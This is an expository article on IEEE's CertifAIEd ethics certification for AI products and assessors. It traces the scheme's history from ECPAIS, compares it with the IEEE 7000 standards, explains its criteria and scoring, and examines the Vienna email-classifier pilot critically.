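# IEEE CertifAIEd (formerly ECPAIS): ethics certification for AI products and the people who assess them

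## What the programme is and how it came about

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary certification scheme for the ethics of artificial intelligence. It is run by the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the arm of the engineering body IEEE that writes technical standards. The scheme has two main parts. A company or public body can submit an AI product for assessment and display a CertifAIEd mark if it passes. An individual can take a course and sit an exam to earn a professional credential. IEEE now presents both as based on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

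IEEE certifies what it calls "autonomous intelligent systems" (AIS), meaning products, services or systems that use AI to make or support decisions. The term covers ordinary software as well as robots and self-driving cars. Vienna, for example, put a program that sorts the city's email through the scheme. For products, IEEE describes four phases: an enquiry that settles the scope, "ethics profiling" to gauge the risk and pick the relevant criteria, the assessment, and the award of the mark. The route for individuals is simpler. IEEE asks applicants for at least one year's experience of using AI at work, and the credential must be renewed after three years.

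### Standards, certificates and marks

An IEEE CertifAIEd mark on an AI product doesn't mean that the product meets an IEEE standard. Much of the confusion about the scheme arises because IEEE is best known for standards such as 802.11, the one behind Wi-Fi, so people who see its mark on a product tend to assume that the product meets one.

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or recommended practice. A standards body adopts it through a formal procedure of drafting and balloting (hence "consensus standard"). Conformity assessment is the separate job of checking whether a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. A manufacturer can do the checking itself and declare the result. If an outside body does the checking and vouches for the result in writing, that statement is a certificate. The mark is the logo that the certificate holder may show to customers.

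What a certificate means depends on which document the assessor checked against. That document may be a consensus standard or, as with CertifAIEd, a list of criteria that the certifying body drew up for the purpose.

### From Ethically Aligned Design to CertifAIEd

The scheme grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. IEEE launched the initiative in April 2016 to get designers and manufacturers to take human well-being into account, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a news item from Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham. The initiative's main work was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles and recommendations with contributions from hundreds of experts, whose first edition came out in April 2019. By then the initiative had also led to two lines of practical work, the P7000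 series of standards projects (the P marks a draft that IEEE has not yet approved) and a certification programme. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019) lists the two separately.

That programme was the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, or ECPAIS, which IEEE announced on 1 October 2018. Its stated aim was to write specifications for certifying and marking AI systems, to advance transparency and accountability and reduce algorithmic bias. The eight founding members were the companies Saidot.ai, Accenture, Combient, Vega Systems and VERSES, the cities of Vienna and Espoo, and Finland's Ministry of Finance. The chair, Meeri Haataja, also chaired the ethics working group of Finland's AI programme. Finnish organisations were heavily represented, and none of the largest AI developers of the day was a founding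 member.

IEEE now describes the scheme as the product of worldwide input since 2018 "through an open process". The launch announcement did invite all interested entities, but on the original programme page IEEE required participants to be corporate members of IEEE SA and set a deadline of 31 March 2019. On the same page, IEEE also described certifying the processes around products, systems and services, rather than the products, systems and services themselves, as it had at the launch. The difference matters to buyers because a well-run development process can still produce a product that behaves badly.

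The expert groups worked quickly, finishing criteria on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias in December 2019. In February 2020 IEEE declared the first phase complete, invited companies and governments to try the criteria in particular industries, and said that a service with a "quality mark" would follow that autumn. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the Viennese utility company Wiener Stadtwerke, called the results "very promising", but this was not really an outside opinion, because the city owns the company and was a founding member.

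When the pandemic led to contact-tracing apps, which use phones to warn people who have been near someone infectious, IEEE SA decided to apply its method to them. In July 2020 it asked for comments on a first set of criteria in *Pandemics & Ethics* (2020). In an article for IEEE, the programme's process architect, Ali Hessami, wrote that such apps might need 60 percent or more of a population to install them, but that engagement had typically failed to reach 20 percent. The reasoning was that independent scrutiny of the apps' ethics might build trust and persuade more people to install them.

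In the October 2020 draft, *Criteria for Addressing Ethical Challenges in Transparency, Accountability, and Privacy*, David, Goldenstein and colleagues (2020) defined an ethical system as one that is reasonable and proportionate. "Reasonable" meant that enough of the public in a given place would think the health benefits outweighed the risks to their privacy and autonomy. They conceded that this was narrower than the notion academics use, but said they needed something an assessor could test. Under this definition, an app's popularity counts towards its being ethical, which many philosophers would dispute. The criteria also did not cover whether the apps worked.

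None of the three original criteria suites dealt with privacy. According to the specification for the general privacy suite (IEEE, 2022), a working group of five people developed it after the first phase. All five had also helped write the contact-tracing draft, which had six authors, so the general suite probably developed from the pandemic work, or at least alongside it.

IEEE changed the programme's name from "ECPAIS" to "CertifAIEd" between October 2020, when a draft still used the old name, and 2022, when it issued the public specifications. Hessami (2024), in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, was still advertising a certificate as "ECPAIS Accredited Assessor" in July 2024.

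The 2022 documents, which IEEE calls ontological specifications, give the top level of each criteria suite and are free to read. Four cover the subjects that IEEE certifies today. Hessami also describes a fifth suite, on responsible governance, which IEEE does not currently offer.

In December 2025 IEEE SA relaunched the scheme as two certifications, one for individuals and one for products. The programme was already seven years old, although ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* called it "new". IEEE published a note for existing holders explaining how their credentials would carry over.

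### How the scheme relates to the IEEE 7000 series

While the certification programme was writing its criteria, other IEEE working groups were turning the P7000 projects into consensus standards. Four of these standards cover topics close to CertifAIEd's. All four are active and free for anyone to download from IEEE.

| Standard | Subject | Approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns during system design | June 2021 | September 2021 |
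| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | December 2021 | March 2022 |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | Data privacy process | February 2022 | April 2022 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | December 2024 | January 2025 |

IEEE 7000, the general standard, sets out processes for identifying stakeholders' values, ranking them, and tracing them from a system's concept into its requirements and design (IEEE, 2021). ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to respect values such as fairness and privacy (ISO, 2022).

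IEEE 7001 centres on a scale of transparency levels that IEEE (2022) describes as measurable and testable, so that an assessor can determine how far a system complies. In *IEEE P7001*, the drafters Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) defined the levels separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE traces the project directly to the principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision.

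The privacy standard, IEEE 7002, is for anyone who handles personal information. It gives organisations procedures, diagrams and checklists for assessing their own privacy practices. It also describes privacy impact assessments, which help them find where controls are needed and confirm that the controls are in place (IEEE, 2022).

IEEE 7003 took the longest, about seven years by Horizon's count. According to IEEE (2025), it includes criteria for choosing the data used to check a system for bias, and guidelines for stating the limits within which an algorithm has been validated. It also has advice on managing users' expectations so that they don't, for instance, mistake a correlation in the output for a cause. The method centres on a "bias profile", according to the working group's page at IEEE. The idea is that developers should keep the bias that makes a recommendation useful and reduce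 the kind that contributes to inequality.

CertifAIEd is not the official test of the 7000 series, though their subjects are close. IEEE (2022) states at the front of the transparency specification that the work is not a consensus standard and is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". The accountability specification from IEEE (2022) and the privacy specification have the same notice. IEEE supplies the transparency and privacy documents "AS IS" and disclaims any warranty of their accuracy or completeness.

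The bibliography of the transparency specification also suggests that the criteria were not based on the 7000-series standards. IEEE presents it as a list of sources for verifying criteria "independently developed" in CertifAIEd. It includes *Ethically Aligned Design*, the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the OECD's recommendation on AI, but no 7000-series standard. Those standards could hardly have served as the basis, because the first three suites were complete in December 2019, two years before IEEE approved its transparency standard and five before it approved the one on bias. Neppel (2022) still listed the privacy and bias standards as projects in February 2022.

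The certification programme and the standards projects share some people. Hessami, the programme's process architect, also chairs the working group behind IEEE 7000. Gerlinde Weger, who chairs the one behind IEEE 7003, belonged to CertifAIEd's expert groups on transparency and privacy. IEEE said at the launch that the programme "complements" the standards projects, which seems accurate. But a CertifAIEd mark does not certify conformity to IEEE 7000, 7001, 7002 or 7003, so a supplier bidding for a tender that requires one of those standards would need separate evidence.

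IEEE certifies against the ECPAIS suites rather than its own standards partly because the suites were quicker to develop. David and colleagues praised the ECPAIS method for producing finished results in months, where traditional standards development takes years. The record supports this, since the first three suites took thirteen months and IEEE 7003 alone took seven years. The drawback is that far fewer people had to agree. IEEE names seventeen members of the transparency group and five for privacy, and the suites did not go through the balloting that a consensus standard requires.

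Some of this material may yet become part of a standard. IEEE SA has issued a Joint Specification V1.0 for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, which draws on CertifAIEd, the German VDE SPEC 90012 and the Positive AI framework. The specification has gone to the IEEE P8000 working group for standardisation, according to Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. Any resulting standard would be a different document from the one used to award today's marks.

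Austrian Standards, Austria's national standards body, offers an alternative by certifying people as "Value-based Engineering Ambassadors". According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*, the certificate is based on ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 itself, combined with elements of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. Its holders have therefore shown competence in an adopted international standard that began at IEEE, while holders of IEEE's own credential have shown competence in the CertifAIEd framework. The Austrian certificate covers only people, so a company cannot use it to certify a product.

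### IEEE's case for a mark

In 2018, IEEE justified the programme mainly as a way to inform the public. AI was spreading into homes, cars and companion robots, and IEEE wrote on its original programme page that such systems "desperately need" an easy visual way to tell consumers whether a recognised body of experts deems them "safe" or "trusted". Shoppers can't inspect a model's training data, so they would have to rely on a label.

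IEEE's current case for the programme is aimed at companies that sell AI products. It argues that qualities such as fairness or accountability are "soft", and that developers will struggle to demonstrate them to the market without a broadly accepted scheme from a recognised body. Small and medium-sized companies often can't hire experts in AI ethics as large ones can, which puts them at a competitive disadvantage. IEEE also warns that a biased system can cost its maker millions in lost business. Its brochure, *AI Ethics Certification*, also lists reduced liability and use of the IEEE brand as benefits.

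The point about small firms is the most persuasive of these. A company with ten engineers and no ethicist gets a set of questions and someone trained to ask them, which has some value even if customers never notice the mark. The claim about demonstrating soft qualities depends on whether buyers recognise the mark and whether a poor product would fail to earn it. IEEE's premise that there is "no generally accepted test or standard approach" to AI ethics is also less true than when the programme began. For transparency, at least, IEEE has had its own standard with testable levels since March 2022.

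## What the criteria require and how they are scored

Each of the four criteria suites starts from a quality that IEEE wants an AI product to have, such as accountability. The suite then lists the factors that support that quality, which IEEE calls drivers, and the factors that work against it, called inhibitors. For example, human oversight is a driver of accountability, and poor record-keeping is an inhibitor.

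Groups of volunteers worked out these factors. According to IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability*, the accountability group drew on law, computer science, safety and auditing, among other fields, and held 16 workshops. The bias and privacy groups also held 16 each. The groups first drew the factors as a diagram, then derived the requirements from it. IEEE includes inhibitors because companies with good intentions can still fail through lack of staff, poor management or technical limits.

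| Suite | Drivers | Inhibitors | Levels of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic bias | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Each factor becomes a goal, and each goal has one or more "ethical foundational requirements" (EFRs), which are the things an applicant has to do. For an inhibitor, that usually means preventing or counteracting it. The first goal in every suite is sound governance of the organisation. The evidence for this goal is nearly identical for transparency, accountability and bias, and includes an organisation chart, named people in charge of risk and legal compliance, and an assessment of potential harms. A company that applies under several suites can therefore reuse much of its paperwork.

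### What the four suites cover

IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* defines transparency vaguely, as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency" and the satisfaction of certain expectations, such as the preservation of autonomy and self-determination. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* defines privacy with the same sentence, changing one word. A definition that fits both qualities equally well gives an assessor little information about either, so in practice assessors have to rely on the requirements to know what each term means. David and colleagues were clearer in their draft for contact-tracing apps. They defined transparency as full disclosure of a system's inputs, process, outputs and outcomes, in a form that a suitably educated person can understand, and privacy as freedom from unacceptable intrusion into someone's private life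 and public identity.

The transparency requirements are more concrete. Users must know when they are dealing with an AI system that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. They must also be able to opt out, for instance by asking for a human operator, and to challenge the system's decisions. Other requirements would be hard for many companies to meet. IEEE wants companies to log the system's behaviour for every input and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit. If the inputs are personal, this creates a large new store of personal data, which the privacy suite then has to cover. Companies must not use trade secrets as a reason to limit transparency, and their lawyers must commit in advance to putting transparency first.

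Ethical accountability means taking responsibility for actions, omissions and outcomes, and for their ethical consequences. IEEE intends this to go further than legal liability. It keeps the responsibility with people because it considers it premature to assign any to AI systems. The criteria require a company to have a "red button" procedure or an equivalent for emergencies, and to measure how quickly and efficiently it can carry it out. They also require human review, which should be proportionate to the product. For an AI chip in a thermostat or fire alarm, IEEE accepts a review at the design and manufacturing stage, with product liability covering later faults. Healthcare robots and systems that make decisions in banking, insurance or human resources need human review throughout their life.

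IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* defines algorithmic bias as recommendations or predictions that disproportionately favour one party over another. This can be harmful, but it can also be deliberate and beneficial, as when a developer adjusts a system to produce fairer outcomes. The suite is therefore meant to keep harmful bias within "established boundaries of acceptance" and does not require a product to be free of bias.

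The most useful requirement in the bias suite may be that a company must tune a system locally and repeat the tests before using it in a new setting. If a bank buys a lending model that works well in Finland and wants to use it in Portugal, IEEE asks for test results on local data and a way for the people affected to give feedback in their own language.

Privacy has the most factors of the four suites, including one on retiring a system. Developers must supply step-by-step instructions for decommissioning it. Whoever controls the system at that point must log the steps taken, and the input and output data from every stage of its life must be deleted. None of the other suites has a similar goal, although a 2023–2024 review of the criteria proposed covering decommissioning under bias as well, according to IEEE Computer Society's *AI Is Everywhere* (2025).

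The privacy suite also covers pressure from governments. Companies must publish their policy on government and police activities related to the system. If a vendor sells the system into a regime "not in alignment with the expectations" of the people who provided the data, IEEE requires a new system trained on data that users have approved. Training a new large model could cost more than the sale is worth.

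### The parts of a requirement

In the public tables, each requirement has labels showing whether it is compulsory, which products it applies to, who must meet it, what the applicant must submit and how the assessor will score it.

IEEE calls compulsory requirements "normative" and recommended ones "instructive". All but two of the requirements in the four public documents are normative. The two instructive ones are in the transparency suite, where IEEE encourages developers to simulate how the system will operate and to model its interactions.

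A product's impact level determines how many requirements it must meet. Low-impact products have the fewest, medium-impact products have more, and high-impact products must meet them all. A product counts as high-impact if it is likely to harm people's health, safety, security or well-being. Each requirement is marked as low (LI), medium (MI) or high impact (HI). This seems to mean that LI requirements apply to every product and HI requirements only to high-impact ones.

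The privacy suite fits this reading. Three of its twelve goals apply at low impact: maintaining a privacy profile, telling people what the system can infer about them, and publishing a policy on government access. Protection against accidental leaks starts to apply at medium impact, and protection against deliberate attacks only at high impact. This order is surprising because even a trivial app may hold names and addresses worth stealing.

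The marks in the other suites are harder to reconcile with the text. Every transparency requirement is marked LI, so all products face the same top-level list. Every requirement in the public accountability and bias tables is marked HI. Read literally, this leaves a low-impact product with no top-level requirements on accountability or bias. IEEE promises in both documents that a subset will apply, but doesn't explain the discrepancy in either. Lower-level requirements can also have their own marks. In the contact-tracing draft, David and colleagues put a high-impact requirement on risk management under a governance goal marked medium. Applicants with low-impact products should ask for the exact list of requirements before starting.

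IEEE assigns each requirement to one or more "duty holders". A developer designs the product or a component of it. An integrator combines components into a complete system and is usually responsible for getting the whole system certified. An operator runs the system as a service, and a maintainer monitors, repairs and upgrades it. Regulators, who enforce laws and standards, are also duty holders, but end users are not. A single company may have several of these roles.

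Including regulators is odd. Nearly every requirement in the accountability suite applies to both them and the companies, even the one on letting users opt out, but a company applying for a certificate can hardly submit evidence on its regulator's behalf.

The evidence column lists what the applicant should submit. David and colleagues asked for a sufficient set of the listed items, preferably all of them, and accepted equivalents. The assessor then makes two judgements. One is whether there are any critical findings, and the other is a score from 1 to 5:

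| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Exceeds the baseline requirements |
| 4 | Sustains them |
| 3 | Meets them (the usual pass mark) |
| 2 | Needs improvement |
| 1 | Does not meet them |

A 3 is normally enough, but IEEE may require more where an element poses a particularly strong risk. The requirement on moving a system to a new context has a different scale, on which the assessor gives 0 for nonconformance, 1 for partial conformance and 2 for conformance. In the 2020 contact-tracing draft, the same five-point scale ran from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", and a 3 was "Average". The newer wording is better because a product can be average in its field and still be bad.

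### An example: justifying the use of protected characteristics

In this invented example, a company sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The program gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment history. In tests with equally qualified applicants, it shortlists 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, mainly because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. To correct this, the developer adds the applicant's sex as an input, and the program gives less weight to gaps in women's careers.

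Sex is a protected characteristic, which means the law generally forbids discrimination based on it. IEEE allows a system to use such characteristics if there is a good reason. For example, a medical system may need different procedures for men and women. Information about a protected characteristic can also help a developer counteract discrimination caused by other factors that correlate with it, which is what the invented company is trying to do.

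The requirement is compulsory, has the high-impact mark, and applies to developers, integrators, operators and maintainers. A hiring tool would probably count as high-impact anyway, since IEEE names employment among the things that biased systems can unfairly deny people. The company has to do three things:

- identify the protected characteristics that the system uses;
- explain what they are for and why using them is appropriate in this context;
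- show that it explored alternatives, and why it decided against them.

As evidence, it must submit a list of the characteristics, a justification that covers whether their use is proportionate, and an account of what would probably happen without them. The evidence column does not include alternatives, so an applicant who works only from that column could miss part of the requirement. The documentation must also be accessible to regulators and the people affected.

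IEEE does not publish a description of what separates a 2 from a 3 on this requirement. The following is one plausible reading.

A company likely to score a 2 submits a short statement that the program uses sex as an input "to improve fairness". The statement includes no test results and doesn't discuss alternatives. It also omits that the program reads graduation years, which reveal people's approximate ages. The company has thought about the problem, but an assessor couldn't tell from this file whether the program needed to use sex as an input.

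To score a 3, the company lists both sex and age. It submits the 40 and 30 percent figures as the results without the correction, and new results of 38 percent for men and 37 percent for women with it. It also reports that it tried the obvious alternative, ignoring career gaps altogether, but this left a gap of 39 to 34 percent because the program also rewards recent experience. The company explains why it thought this gap was too large, justifies or removes the use of graduation years, and gives job applicants a readable summary.

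Even with this file, an assessor could reasonably ask whether it is proportionate to give no adjustment to a father who took the same time off. Treating men's and women's careers differently may also be illegal where the employer is hiring. The company would have to address this under the governance goal, which includes legal compliance. A 3 on protected characteristics would show that the company had reasons and tested them, but it wouldn't settle whether the tool was fair.

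### What the evidence can and cannot show

Hessami says the programme aims for "SMART" criteria, meaning specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound ones. Some of the requirements meet that standard, such as timing an emergency response, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether a company puts transparency ahead of legal exposure "at all levels". IEEE accepts the absence of court cases over the product's transparency as one piece of evidence for that goal, which favours new products with few customers. The list of requirements also mistakenly includes the "presence" of such cases.

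Most of the evidence consists of policies, charts, manuals, logs and minutes, but applicants must also report how accurate their AI is and, for bias, submit records of performance before and after they intervened to correct a problem. Applicants supply these results themselves, and the public tables contain no test for the assessor to run on the product. An assessor can learn a good deal from documents, for instance that nobody is responsible for acting on complaints, but would find it much harder to discover that a company chose favourable test data.

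The weakness is clearest in the requirement against "rubber stamping", IEEE's term for following the letter of an ethical requirement with as little effort as possible. To show that it isn't doing this, a company needs an ethics policy that it can implement and measure, and its board must discuss ethics regularly. IEEE's list of evidence includes organisation charts, annual reports, board minutes and a register of ethical issues, all of which a company could produce while still rubber stamping. The list also includes questionnaires completed by business partners and other interested outsiders. These are harder to fake, although a supplier may not want to criticise a customer. For a related goal, IEEE adds interviews with employees and clients, which would be a good place for an assessor to start when checking whether the policy is real.

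Bias raises a different problem, because much depends on numbers that the applicant chooses. The company sets the performance threshold its system has to reach and decides how biased the results must become before it intervenes. The makers of the invented hiring tool could promise to act when the gap between men and women reached 5 percentage points, or 15. IEEE asks for a "clear justification" of the threshold, but the public criteria give no limit.

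IEEE's reason is that bias depends heavily on the context and on who is affected. It also considers bias impossible to avoid completely, because every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic. Developers therefore have to make trade-offs, for instance between overall accuracy and equal rates of false positives (cases that the system wrongly flags) across groups.

This is a good argument against a single limit for all products, since a gap that is tolerable in film recommendations may be unacceptable in cancer screening, but a weaker one against common measures within one field. For example, IEEE could use a "profile", a version of a suite adapted to a particular sector, to require every hiring tool to report its shortlisting rates by sex and age without fixing the limits. Under the general criteria, two hiring tools with very different gaps could both get a 3,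 so a buyer needs to see the thresholds as well as the certificate.

The buyer can't look up the full criteria either, because only the top level of each suite is public. Two suites have one more level below it, and the other two have two more. Applicants do see what they have to meet, since IEEE writes in its brochure that they collect evidence for "each of the criteria provided" and that an assessor clarifies the requirements. But the unpublished part is substantial, since the assessment of Vienna's email classifier used 43 criteria and the four public documents together contain only 36 goals.

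The contact-tracing draft gives some idea of what the lower levels may look like, because David and colleagues published them for that one application. They divided twelve top-level goals into an average of eight parts each, in tables that take up more than a hundred pages. Under governance, for instance, a company had to show that its staff were competent through training records, attendance logs and regular tests of what they had learned. It also had to record all complaints against the organisation and its senior managers, upheld or not. This evidence is far more specific than an organisation chart and would be harder for a poorly run company to fake, but it is still mostly paperwork.

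The missing levels also make scores harder to interpret. IEEE describes the overall score for a goal as an aggregate of how well the product satisfies the goals beneath it, but publishes no formula. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a 5 on staff training can make up for a 2 on handling complaints. A buyer can ask the supplier for the individual scores and the criteria they refer to.

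## Taking a product through certification: the Vienna email classifier

Before an assessor scores a product, the applicant and IEEE must agree on what the product is, how risky it is and which criteria it has to meet. Those decisions strongly affect how hard the certificate is to earn. The best-documented example is a program that sorts customer emails for a Viennese energy supplier. In 2021 it became the first real product to complete the procedure.

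### The four phases

| Phase | Who acts | What changes hands | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Applicant and authorised assessor | A description of the product, its data and its setting | Scope of the assessment and the certificate |
| Ethics profiling | Assessor, with the applicant's team | An "Ethical Risk and Reward Profile" | Level of risk and applicable suites |
| Assessment | Applicant, with feedback from the assessor | Criteria go to the applicant, who returns evidence and a Case for Ethics | What the applicant will claim, and on what evidence |
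| Certification and mark | Certifier | An assessment report and, after a pass, a certificate | Whether the product passes |

In the enquiry, the applicant explains how the product works in its intended setting, which decisions it supports and whom it affects. According to the IEEE SA brochure, the two sides also discuss the timeframe, the budget and the staff involved. IEEE gives no standard price or duration for certification, since both depend on the product's size and scope.

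CertifAIEd uses ethics profiling instead of a fixed checklist. According to *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process*, IEEE SA's guide for developers, the assessors consider 26 ethical values, such as dignity, trust and fairness. For each value, they think of concrete situations in which the product might support or undermine it, then estimate how likely and how serious the effects would be. The applicant takes part, and according to IEEE SA's brochure, both parties agree on the values affected. It makes sense to involve developers because they know their product best, but they also have a reason to prefer a low rating, which means fewer criteria. The assessor depends heavily on what the developers disclose at this stage.

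The assessment requires the most work from the applicant. The assessor supplies the criteria, explains what they require and comments on the evidence as it comes in. The applicant then writes the Case for Ethics on an IEEE template, arguing that the product and its use are ethically sound and giving evidence for each criterion. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power write "safety cases" on much the same principle. Hessami also lists a register of ethical issues among the scheme's tools.

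By this point the assessor has been coaching the applicant, so the independence of the result depends mainly on the last phase. In IEEE SA's brochure, an "Authorized Certifier" independently reviews the case, writes the assessment report, issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to a registry. The guide for developers, from about 2025, describes the same arrangement. But at the relaunch in December 2025, the mark's issuer was IEEE Conformity Assessment, IEEE's own certification programme.

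It isn't clear how much has changed in practice. On a recent certificate for a product from the Austrian company Digicust, IEEE states that an "assessment collaborator" assessed the product under IEEE's policies. The certificate carries the name of IEEE SA's managing director, but the German testing company TÜV SÜD says its own experts issued it. An applicant should ask during the enquiry who will review the case and who will sign the certificate.

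### The pilot at Wiener Stadtwerke

Wiener Stadtwerke, owned by the City of Vienna, provides services including public transport, energy, parking and cemeteries to more than two million customers. Its energy company, Wien Energie, receives more than 1,000 emails a day. A staff member used to skim each email and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which determined the team that would handle it. This took less than 30 seconds per email, but it filled one person's working day.

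Dietmar Schabus is the data scientist who built the program that took over this task, and his account for IEEE SA is the fullest public description of its certification. When the company started the project in 2019, it already had several hundred thousand emails that staff had sorted by hand, which made good training data. The program only chooses the category. A person still reads every email, decides what to do and replies to the customer.

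In slides from 2019, IEEE planned trials of the certification programme, then still called ECPAIS, for which members could volunteer real uses of AI. Two trials apparently took place that September, one on customer emails and the other on sentiment analysis (software that judges the mood of a text). Wiener Stadtwerke may have supplied the emails, since the city of Vienna was a founding member. But the published accounts of the Vienna pilot don't mention an earlier trial, and Schabus calls the pilot the first real-world test of CertifAIEd.

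The pilot began with the company explaining to five IEEE experts the program's purpose, architecture and training data, and how it would affect staff and their work. The experts then rated how likely the program was to undermine each of the 26 values at Wiener Stadtwerke. Schabus mentions only likelihood, whereas IEEE SA now also includes severity. The experts found the program low-risk overall and chose accountability as the most relevant suite.

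Because of the low rating, the company had to address only some of the accountability criteria, but that still left 43. The high-impact marks in the public suite therefore don't mean that makers of low-risk products will have almost nothing to do.

Only six of the 43 criteria seem to be public. They appear in BMF's *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2022), a set of slides from an event on AI in public administration, which the Austrian finance ministry (BMF) published. Schabus and Clara Neppel of IEEE, who presented the pilot there, divided the examples into two groups:

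- **More technical:** error analysis, hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings that control how a model learns), and mitigating false positives or false alarms.
- **More organisational:** human authority and autonomy, adopting a layered approach, and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference".

Plattform Industrie 4.0's *vertrauenswürdige KI mit IEEE* (2022), a summary of an earlier talk by Schabus, lists the same six. Some match the factors in the public accountability suite fairly well. For instance, error analysis probably belongs under IEEE's inhibitor "random and systematic errors", and human authority under human oversight. It is harder to guess what "adopting a layered approach" required of an email classifier.

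The company's technical evidence consisted of architecture descriptions, implementation details, screenshots and results of data analysis. Its office documents included strategy papers, definitions of roles and processes, organisation charts, and slides and minutes from meetings. Wiener Stadtwerke has not published its answers, so the following examples are only guesses at what would satisfy the criteria. For error analysis, a company could show which categories the program most often confuses. For human authority, it could describe how an employee moves a wrongly sorted email to the right team.

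The finished Case for Ethics was 150 pages long. IEEE SA confirmed that it justified certification and returned a report with feedback on every criterion, including how fully the experts thought it was met and what the company could improve. Schabus found "many useful pointers" in the feedback, but he doesn't give the scores or say how often the program chooses the wrong category.

Below his article, a reader considering the framework asked for the full report or a contact in Vienna, and asked what the 26 values and 43 criteria were. No answer appears there. Schabus's 2022 slides include his contact details, so a prospective applicant could try asking him.

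The pilot was also less independent than the procedure IEEE now describes. According to the slides, the five experts led the risk rating, the choice of suite and the evaluation of the finished case. Schabus doesn't mention a separate certifier. IEEE SA needed a first success for its new scheme, and it had close ties to the applicant's owner, the City of Vienna. In Emerj's *Establishing AI Ethics*, Konstantinos Karachalios, then IEEE SA's managing director, counted the city among the programme's "first customers–more like partners".

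The experts' detailed feedback suggests that they took the work seriously, and none of this means that they were lenient. Schabus concludes that the framework is practical for applicants and strict enough to protect the people affected. He is a good witness on its practicality because he did the work, but in calling it strict enough he was judging the scrutiny of his own program.

### Suites, boundaries and the amount of evidence

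Assessing the program on accountability alone kept the work manageable but left out subjects that matter to Wien Energie's customers. Their emails can contain names, addresses and details of unpaid bills, and the company used several hundred thousand of them to train the program. The privacy suite would have covered this use of personal data directly. European data protection law applies in any case, which makes the omission easier to defend, but the certificate does not show compliance with that law.

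Bias is the more interesting omission. Suppose that a program like this misdirects 3 percent of emails in fluent German and 9 percent of those from people still learning the language, who write a tenth of all emails. The overall error rate would be 3.6 percent, which might look acceptable in an error analysis even though learners' emails would be misdirected three times as often as other customers'. The bias suite is meant to find such differences. For an email sorter the consequence may be only a slower reply, so the experts could reasonably have decided that a second suite wasn't worth the effort. An applicant whose program ranks requests by urgency would have a much weaker case for leaving out the bias suite.

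The boundary of the system matters as much as the choice of suites. Here the program only assigned each email a category, and a person read the email afterwards. That probably helped it get a low rating, since the person would usually notice a wrong category before replying. But the reader can't prevent every harm. If an email from a customer who can't pay a bill goes to the wrong team, the customer may wait longer for help even if the reply is faultless.

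With a wider boundary, the experts would have had to examine all of customer service, including how staff treat people who complain or fall behind with payments. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, so a narrow boundary was sensible. But the low rating then depends on staff continuing to handle the emails. If Wien Energie let the program answer routine emails by itself, the experts' reasoning would no longer apply, even if the program sorted emails exactly as before. An applicant should write such conditions into the scope, and a buyer should ask whether they still hold.

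The amount of evidence is harder to justify. In her part of the slides, Neppel promised that the effort of an assessment would be "proportionate to the risk/reward profile". Yet Wiener Stadtwerke wrote 150 pages, or about three and a half for each criterion, about a low-risk program that saved one employee from daily sorting. The slides describe this as "einiges an Arbeit" (quite a bit of work). They give a volume of 1,000 to 2,000 emails and letters a day by October 2022, so the program may have been saving more than one person's time by then. Even so, a company that considered only these savings would probably not have sought certification.

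The effort makes more sense for an organisation that plans to use AI repeatedly. Role definitions and strategy papers can be reused for the next application, and Schabus expected later assessments to be easier. Wiener Stadtwerke also had more than 15,000 employees and already had such documents. A company of ten people might have to write most of them from scratch. If its product is as harmless as an email sorter, it should first find out whether any customer would pay more for a certified version.

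### What the certificate covered

IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (15 November 2021) announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark. It linked the award to the city's strategy of "Digital Humanism", an approach to technology that puts people's needs first, and described all four criteria suites. It didn't mention emails, Wien Energie or that the experts had used only the accountability suite. IEEE had examined one email classifier at a city-owned utility, against part of one suite, but a reader could easily have concluded that it had examined the city's use of AI in general.

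That impression has lasted. IEEE now says it issues a certificate "for the product that was assessed", but on the same page it presents the city as the holder of the mark. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the account of the pilot under the city's name. The utility, Wiener Stadtwerke, was more precise in *Simply digital*, a page from its annual report, where it wrote "Our program is certified" and explained that the program evaluates customer requests.

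Privacy is a source of similar confusion. In the 2021 announcement, Peter Weinelt explained the decision to seek certification by saying that data security and data protection "must be at the forefront" when using AI. IEEE still displays this quotation on its overview page for the scheme, although the experts did not assess the program against the privacy suite. IEEE also describes Weinelt as deputy director general of the City of Vienna, while *Nachhaltigkeitsbericht 2024*, Wiener Stadtwerke's sustainability report, lists him as a member of the utility's management.

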